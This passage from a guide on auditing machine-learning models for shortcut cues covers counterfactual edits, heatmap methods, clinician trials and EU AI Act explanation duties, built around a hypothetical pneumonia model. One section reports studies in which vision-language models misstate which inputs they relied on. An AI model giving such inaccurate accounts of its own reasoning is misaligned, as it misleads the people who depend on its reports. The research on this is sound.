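For the pneumonia model, the relevant patients are healthy ones whose X-rays carry the marker of the hospital with many cases. Suppose the model flags 60 of 200 such patients, compared with 30 of 200 healthy patients with other markers. Over both groups it flags 90 of 400, or 22.5 per cent, so the two-proportion z statistic is

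z = (0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6

If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in this direction would occur about once in 6,000 samples.

Including patients with pneumonia would weaken the screen. When a patient with pneumonia has that marker, the model may flag them because of their lungs or because of the marker, and it would be correct either way.

The screen still compares different people. The hospital with many cases may also treat more patients with scarring or heart failure, whose lungs can resemble those of someone with pneumonia. The model might then flag more of that hospital's patients without pneumonia, even if it doesn't use the marker at all. Testing 20,000 patients instead of 400 would make the difference more certain but would not explain it. Editing the marker on the same patient's X-ray removes this problem because the lungs stay the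 same.

### From the screen to the edits

Ravuru and Srivastava automated both stages for text. Their main test used MNLI, a public collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They audited two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established some of the shortcuts these models use.

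GPT-4o proposed candidate cues without access to the labels. It wrote each one as a short line of code, such as a check for the word "never", that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Ravuru and Srivastava kept ten of the 625 candidates after removing duplicates and testing the cues' association with the labels on two separate parts of the data.

GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a cue while preserving the correct answer. The line of code checked that the cue was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the answer hadn't changed. A cue counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the audited model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

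All ten cues passed the screen for both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. An auditor who used only the screen would have reported four cues for RoBERTa that the edits did not support. The strength of a cue's association with the label was also a poor guide to the edit results, as these four examples show. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue, so 1 means no association.

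| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | No | No |

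Removing shared words had the largest effect, lowering the probability by 15 points, and removing negation lowered it by 7.9 points. The cue in the last row may have failed the test because there was too little data. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation, but only 27 distinct examples were available. By the paper's estimate, a test of that size had a 34 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with a model that does not use the cue, but "not confirmed" would be a safer description.

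Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where a model decides whether the writer liked the film. The cues were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and the edits confirmed none of the five they could test on one dataset and none of the eight on another. The average changes were 0.26 and 0.67 points. They had expected this, since such words express the opinion the model is supposed to detect and are not shortcuts.

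But the result shows only that the model did not depend on these particular words. The model may still use them, because every edit had to preserve the reviewer's opinion. A rewritten review could replace "terrible" with another negative word that gave the model equivalent evidence.

A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. The whole run for the sentence pairs cost under ten dollars in language model fees, so cost is unlikely to deter anyone auditing a text classifier.

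### Regions of an image

A program can find and delete the word "never", but a cue in an image may have no clear boundary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding candidate regions. The auditor must name a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR then compares heatmaps from the audited model with those from a reference model, trained for the same task on balanced data, and those from a model trained to predict the attribute.

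OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks them by attribution and combines the rankings over all test images. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking explains. The result is a partial correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They chose 10,000 training images in which, with 50 exceptions, all the women had fluid and none of the men did. The partial correlation was 0.91 for one common network. It fell towards zero as they added exceptions, as it should if it tracks reliance on sex as a shortcut.

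Similar heatmaps are only correlational evidence, so Achara and colleagues also intervened inside the network. They weakened the features from regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and strengthened those from regions linked to the task. They tested this on a network that classified hair colour in photographs of faces, with gender as the attribute. Accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. When the researchers applied the same weights in the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1 per cent, so random reweighting did not explain the improvement.

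The corresponding changes for chest X-rays were small. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent for one network and fell from 34.6 to 33.4 per cent for another. Signs of a patient's sex are probably spread over much of an X-ray, which makes them hard to suppress without also suppressing signs of disease.

OSCAR's combined ranking can hide a shortcut that only some images contain. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore computed a map for each image and grouped images whose maps had similar patterns. They tested the maps by masking one eighth of each image, either in regions linked to the task, in regions linked to the shortcut, or in random regions outside the main shortcut area. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network.

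| Images | Task regions masked | Random regions masked | Shortcut regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −10.5 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Birds | −26.5 | −8.7 | +1.3 |
| Chest X-rays | −4.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Skin lesions | −2.5 | −3.6 | −0.3 |

In the first three rows, masking the task regions caused a larger drop than masking the same area at random, which is good evidence that the networks relied on those regions. The skin lesions are an exception. Random masks also sometimes caused the larger drop in other tests with smaller regions, and Achara and colleagues suspect that the masks made the images too unlike the training data.

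The networks may have used the shortcuts despite the results in the last column. The test sets were balanced, so the shortcut pointed to the right label in half of the images and to the wrong one in the other half. Removing it should make the network lose some correct answers in the first half and gain some in the second, and the two effects can cancel out.

The researchers therefore also report the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. On the chest X-rays, masking the shortcut regions narrowed a 41.4-point gap by 5.9 points, only slightly more than the average of 5.7 for random masks. Masks fitted to each X-ray separately narrowed the gap by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random ones.

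### A gap that closes for the wrong reason

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier that flags TikTok clips unsuitable for children. The classifier uses the video frames and a text field that combines transcribed speech with on-screen text. They compared its error rates on safe clips across languages. It wrongly flagged 16.7 per cent of safe clips with no detected language and 8.7 per cent of safe English clips, a gap of 8.0 points.

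They then removed one input at a time to see which was responsible for the gap. The gap stayed the same without the speech and without the on-screen text, but vanished when they replaced the video with blank frames. This suggests that the video caused the unequal treatment, but may not be enough to establish it.

Without the video, the classifier flagged all 790 clips. It therefore wrongly flagged 100 per cent of the safe clips in every language, so the gap between languages fell to zero. Overall accuracy fell from 94.9 per cent only to 74.7 per cent because 74.7 per cent of the test clips were harmful. Reporting the false positive rate for each language alongside the gap would reveal the failure.

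The same could happen with the pneumonia model. If it flagged every patient when given a blank X-ray, the difference in false alarms between hospitals would disappear, but the hospitals would learn nothing about the marker.

The original gap was also too uncertain to explain. It was the difference between 2 of 12 safe clips with no detected language and 4 of 46 safe English clips, so only 58 of the 790 clips contributed to it. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that their test had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. An auditor who reported the sample as 790 clips would overstate the evidence.

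They found a clearer difference between Vietnamese and English in how much text reached the classifier. The software splits words into fragments called word pieces and keeps only the first 64, and Vietnamese needs more of them for the same amount of text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57 per cent of its text, compared with 76 per cent for English. Nobody has yet shown that this truncation changes any decision. Testing that would take another intervention, such as retraining the classifier with a higher limit.

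### Asking a model which input it used

An auditor can ask a vision-language model what it relied on, then test its answer as they would test a heatmap, by changing the input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave each model one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked for the film's genres. They also asked it to predict its answer with both inputs and to state whether the one it had was sufficient. They then supplied the missing input and compared the answers.

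| Task | Answers the models predicted would change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Network flow, from text and a diagram | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Symmetry of a function, from text and a graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |

These are medians across models and missing inputs. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed.

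Part of the difference comes from the method. A film can have several genres, and adding or dropping one counted as a change, but a looser rule lowered the figure only to 62.9 per cent. The prompt also told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, so the wording explains much of the models' apparent confidence. Even so, the actual change exceeded the predicted change in 52 of 64 comparisons across four alternative wordings.

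The models' answers rarely included a warning that an input was insufficient. For films, a warning appeared in only 13.9 per cent of the cases in which the missing input later changed the answer. A warning also did little to predict a change, because the answer changed in 77.6 per cent of the film cases with a warning and in about 70 per cent of all film cases. Javadov and colleagues describe the warnings as precise on the basis of the 77.6 per cent figure. On the driving questions the warnings were much more informative, with a median precision of 100 per cent when only 28.7 per cent of all answers changed.

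Models also misdescribed their reliance when they had both inputs. Their accounts implied that the plot summary alone would have produced the same genres for 49 per cent of films and the poster alone for 8 per cent. When the researchers ran the models on each input separately, the figures were 26 and 17 per cent. Neither input alone reproduced the answer for 38 per cent of films, while the models' accounts implied 14 per cent.

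Zhao and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in their audit of power-grid diagnosis. Three open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, received a description of the network, a set of measurements and a written incident report. Each model stated how much it had relied on each source. The researchers removed the sources one at a time to measure actual reliance, then compared the stated and measured shares with weights they had fixed in advance from engineering rules.

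In the harder scenarios, the incident report either revealed the answer or contradicted the other evidence. In these scenarios, the models' stated shares matched the engineering weights slightly better than their behaviour did, by 0.024 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 (95 per cent interval 0.011 to 0.036). When the report revealed the answer, removing it lowered performance by 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the report had no weight under the engineering rules.

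That similarity scale makes discrepancies look small. Suppose the rules assign 70 per cent of the weight to the network description and 30 per cent to the measurements, but the model actually relies 50 per cent on the network description, 30 per cent on the measurements and 20 per cent on the incident report, which it should not need. The similarity is still 0.94. Typical scores for actual behaviour in the harder scenarios were between 0.90 and 0.98, so they do not rule out this kind of reliance.

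### Backup cues

Removing one cue may change nothing if another carries the same information, as with the model that could use either the X-ray or the note. Suppose the pneumonia model can recognise a hospital by its marker or by the inverted colours of its portable X-rays, and raises the score if either is present. An auditor who took an X-ray with both cues and removed only one at a time would see no change in the score, and would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

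Adding the marker to an X-ray that has neither cue would reveal the reliance. But if the model responds only when both cues are present, this test would miss it, and the marker would have to be removed from an X-ray that has both.

| | Add one cue to an X-ray with neither | Remove one cue from an X-ray with both |
|---|---|---|
| Model needs either cue | Score rises | No change |
| Model needs both cues | No change | Score falls |

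It is therefore worth testing in both directions, and changing suspected cues together as well as separately. Ten cues form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so an auditor will usually have to choose combinations of cues that plausibly carry the same information, such as several that indicate the same hospital.

In the tasks that Javadov and colleagues studied, models could often reach the same answer from either input alone. On the questions about functions, they gave the same answer from the text alone, the graph alone and both together in 80.9 per cent of cases. In those cases, removing one input at a time cannot show which input a model used. Zhao and colleagues mark a case as inconclusive when no removal changes the output, which is better than dividing the credit equally among the inputs.

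The models' own accounts agreed with human annotation more often than the results of changing the input did. This makes the accounts more plausible, but it does not show that they are more faithful. For the driving questions, annotators had identified the camera that showed the answer. When a model's account named one set of cameras as sufficient by itself, that set included the annotated camera 97.3 per cent of the time. When running the model on each set separately singled one out, the figure was 86.9 per cent. The annotation records where the evidence was, not what the model used, so a model could name the right set from general knowledge of which view ought to matter.

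Removing several cues at once can make each cue appear responsible for the effects of the others. When a sentence contained several cues, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together by default. In a test on toxic online comments, this lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points for comments with interjections. When they removed only the interjections, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). BERT may have used the interjections but relied on other cues once the interjections were gone, or the other cues may have caused nearly all of the drop. Separating these explanations would require removing the other cues while keeping the interjections.

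### Edits that change too much

An auditor can paste a hospital marker into an image without changing any pixel outside the pasted rectangle. Many other cues, such as the type of scanner, affect the whole image, so the auditor needs a generative model to edit them. Cooke and colleagues' RoentMod adds a disease finding to a real chest X-ray in response to a text prompt and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, described earlier, also uses generative models to make its edits.

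Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measured how well edits to an X-ray preserve the features they are not meant to change in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. One edit changes whether the X-ray appears to have been taken from the front or the back of the patient. A separate classifier confirmed the new view in 99.6 per cent of cases. After the edit, a classifier for the patient's sex was still correct in 94.8 per cent of cases, but one for fluid around the lungs matched the original diagnosis in only 72.6 per cent. Some of those mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes. Even so, an auditor who used such edits to test whether the view affects a diagnosis could not assume that the signs of disease had stayed the same.

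Before using the edits, the auditor can run the same checks on a sample of them and ask radiologists who do not know the test's purpose whether the lungs look different. If the edit often alters the lungs, a change in the pneumonia score is not evidence about the cue.

### Cues that nobody has named

Every intervention in this section requires a suspected driver to test. OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, and a test for reliance on sex alone would not reveal reliance on the hospital marker. Generating candidate drivers automatically widens the search, but the candidates in *UNMASK* must be rules that a program can evaluate as true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or style.

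Heatmaps remain useful because they can highlight a cue that nobody suspected, such as the source tag on the horse pictures. If changing the marker doesn't affect the model's output, the test rules out reliance only on the marker, and only for the change that the auditor made.

### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Changing an input shows how the model's output depends on it. Swapping the marker changes the score even though the patient's lungs are the same. Editing an X-ray to look like an older person's shows how the model responds to signs of age, not how ageing affects the risk of pneumonia. Xing and colleagues make this distinction, describing such edits as questions about appearance rather than clinical actions.

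If changing a hospital's marker in an image changes the model's prediction, the model could be using the marker as a sign of disease, or it could be using it to correct for that hospital's darker images. To find out which, the auditor would have to check whether the original marker makes predictions more accurate for that hospital's patients, both ill and healthy.

A seven-point rise after the swap suggests that seven more in every 100 healthy patients at the hospital with the fewest cases would receive false alarms if the hospital started using the other marker. It doesn't measure the false alarms they receive now, because their real X-rays carry the hospital's own marker. To estimate how many false alarms the other marker causes today, the auditor would have to make the reverse swap on X-rays of healthy patients at the hospital with the most cases.

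## Reporting a reliance finding and how readers use it

An auditor who finds that the pneumonia model responds to the hospital marker has to explain this to managers and doctors. The hospitals may also want to show doctors a heatmap, or separate results for the X-ray and the note, beside each prediction. In several experiments, such information often made people follow a model more without making them better at spotting its errors.

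### Advice split by modality

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none worked in the trade. Each judged 16 listings with photographs and technical specifications, and received advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers.

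The researchers ran the model on each listing with the photographs alone, with the specifications alone, and with both. They then randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays.

| Display | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall advice and separate advice from each modality | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
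| Overall advice with a written explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All advice, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The overall advice was correct for 75 per cent of the listings, so someone who always followed it would have been more accurate than the average person in every group. This is also why the fullest display led to the best decisions. People who saw it followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the overall advice, which raised their accuracy by about 7 points, and rejected wrong advice less often, which lowered it by about 2.

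The same two changes would have lowered accuracy if the model had been right less than about 47 per cent of the time. A model that relies on a shortcut can easily fall below that rate for patients whose marker points to the wrong diagnosis.

Across both pairs of displays, explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which was narrowly statistically significant, and the separate advice raised it by 2.2 points, which was not. Neither made people measurably better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

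Mishra and colleagues also chose the listings so that the overall advice was correct 75 per cent of the time whether or not the photographs and specifications led to the same answer. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people treated it as confirmation. When the two agreed, showing the separate advice made people follow correct advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) and reject wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Showing it made almost no difference when the two disagreed.

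Only eight of the listings with agreement had wrong advice, so the size of that last drop is uncertain. The participants never learned whether they were right, and outside the experiment, agreement may well be a useful sign. But both pieces of advice came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A pneumonia model might give a high score to the X-ray because of the marker and to the note because of the word "cough", and a doctor could mistake the two scores for independent findings.

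The separate advice is not an attribution, because it does not measure how much each modality contributed to the combined answer. Showing people percentage shares might affect them differently.

### Doctors and biased models

A randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States tested whether explanations keep them from being misled by a biased model. The clinicians read short case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. Without a model, they were correct 73.0 per cent of the time.

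| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations marked the areas of the X-ray that the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this problem, but most of the harm to their accuracy remained. The explanations improved accuracy with the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but the trial gives no reason to rely on them as a safeguard.

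Studies of ordinary models have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the model's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the second gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were not significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, although 20 of the 76 did worse.

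That kind of gain does not show that doctors can detect a faulty model. If the model is usually right, they can gain just by following it more often, as the car buyers did.

The effect may also depend on experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the model, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. Both results make sense if novices give explanations more weight, which helps them when the model's advice is right and harms them when it is wrong.

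Asking doctors whether they trust the explanations is not enough to establish whether they rely on the model's advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility* also describes clinicians who said they were sceptical of a model's advice but relied on it anyway.

Researchers have found odd predictors by inspecting models outside the clinic. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The researchers had an easier task than a doctor interpreting a coloured patch on one patient's X-ray, because they were examining the whole model and the feature had a name anyone could understand.

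In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when they saw uninformative explanations than when they saw none. Hospitals should therefore not show doctors an attribution that has failed a relevant check.

Warnings are more promising. In the 200-person study of dog breed classifiers described earlier, only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the models with shortcuts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt the bias of an AI in a fictitious diagnosis task. A report on the pneumonia model should therefore state the known error near the top, before any heatmap.

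### Correlated features at a bank

In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino tested attribution on artificial data resembling what banks use to assess credit risk. Their June 2026 article appeared on a Bank of England staff blog and gives their own views, not the Bank's policy.

The researchers generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. They trained four types of model on each dataset and ranked the features using SHAP, LIME, scrambling and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. They compared these rankings with the true order of the weights and repeated the procedure 500 times.

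The rankings were almost perfect when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation with the true order was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Half of the feature pairs had a correlation below about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino call mild, but some pairs had much stronger correlations, and these may have caused much of the ranking error.

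The paper concludes that common attribution methods become unreliable under realistic conditions. However, its test compares attributions with the rule that generated the data, and an accurate model need not follow that rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence against treating an attribution ranking as a list of the causes of loan defaults than against using it to describe a model.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting attributions for groups of related features and examining how the output changes when the inputs change. Both suggestions apply to hospital records as much as to loans.

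### The duty to explain in EU law

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities for providing information that helps to explain its output. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

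*Article 86* of the Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, but only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

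An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed some of these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new dates for Articles 13 and 14, and the institute's page on *Article 86* gives the date for the right to an explanation.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | Mainly the provider | 2 December 2027 |
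| Articles 13 and 14, for products covered by Annex I | Mainly the provider | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, for most uses listed in Annex III | The deployer | 2 August 2026 |

It is unclear how much effect Article 86 has before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

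The pneumonia model would probably count as a medical device, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives August 2028 as the deadline for such devices. That status alone would not give patients a right under Article 86, which covers only uses in Annex III. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* therefore overstates the Act's reach when it says the Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users.

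None of these articles prescribes a test of faithfulness. Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, so a false statement about what a heatmap shows could break the law. But a deployer could clearly describe a system's role in a decision without attribution, and could also unknowingly provide an unfaithful heatmap. An auditor should therefore not treat compliance with a duty to explain as evidence that an explanation matches the model.

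### A model report for the pneumonia software

All the numbers in this short report are invented. Its attribution entry condenses the earlier ten-item checklist. A report that ranked correlated features would also need the disclosure about unstable rankings.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model flags more healthy patients when their X-rays carry the marker of the hospital with the most pneumonia cases. |
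| Accuracy | 92% of 4,000 test patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data (95% interval 91 to 93) |
| Accuracy where the marker conflicts with the label | 74% of 700 patients (71 to 77). These are 660 healthy patients at the hospital with the most cases and 40 patients with pneumonia at the hospital with the fewest. |
| Attribution | Shapley values for the log-odds, from 500 random orders, with the note unchanged. The baseline is 200 X-rays drawn equally from all the hospitals, with independent filling. Over 500 patients, the marker received 18% of the total absolute attribution, the largest share of any of 196 regions. |
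| Checks passed | The heatmaps changed when random numbers replaced the network's weights. Pasting in another marker from the same hospital changed the share of patients flagged by only 0.3 points (−0.5 to 1.1). |
| Check failed | In a trial with planted symbols, radiologists who saw the heatmaps suspected the symbol in 40 of 100 networks that did not use it. |
| Intervention | Among 1,000 healthy patients at the hospital with the fewest cases, swapping the marker raised the number flagged from 40 to 110, or 7.0 points (5.2 to 8.8). The threshold set in advance was 5 points. |
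| Not tested | The swap on patients with pneumonia, the reverse swap, differences in contrast between scanners, retrained versions of the model, and whether heatmaps help doctors to catch its errors |

An unwary author might turn the same results into the following summary, in which every sentence contains an unsupported step.

| Overclaim | Unsupported step |
|---|---|
| "The model reads chest X-rays with 92 per cent accuracy." | Accuracy does not show that the model used the lungs. |
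| "The marker reduces its accuracy to 74 per cent." | The 700 patients may also be harder to diagnose for other reasons. |
| "The marker decides 18 per cent of diagnoses." | The figure is an average share of credit against one baseline, not a share of patients. |
| "Our validated heatmaps prove this." | The random-weights check can reject a method but cannot confirm one, and the trial produced many false alarms. |
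| "Because of the marker, seven in every 100 healthy patients now get a false alarm." | The rise appeared at one hospital after a swap. Its real X-rays carry a different marker. |
| "Without the markers, the model will use the lungs." | Nobody tested the model without markers, and it might use scanner contrast instead. |
| "Until then, doctors can spot the errors on the heatmap." | Nobody tested this, and explanations did little for clinicians with a biased model. |

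The hospitals could test the last claim before relying on it. They could show radiologists the model's predictions with and without heatmaps, include enough patients for whom the marker is misleading, and count separately how often the radiologists follow correct predictions and reject wrong ones. They could also shuffle some of the explanations without telling the radiologists, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did with clinicians in ten cases. If the radiologists did as well with shuffled heatmaps as with the real ones, any benefit would not come from what the heatmaps showed about the model.
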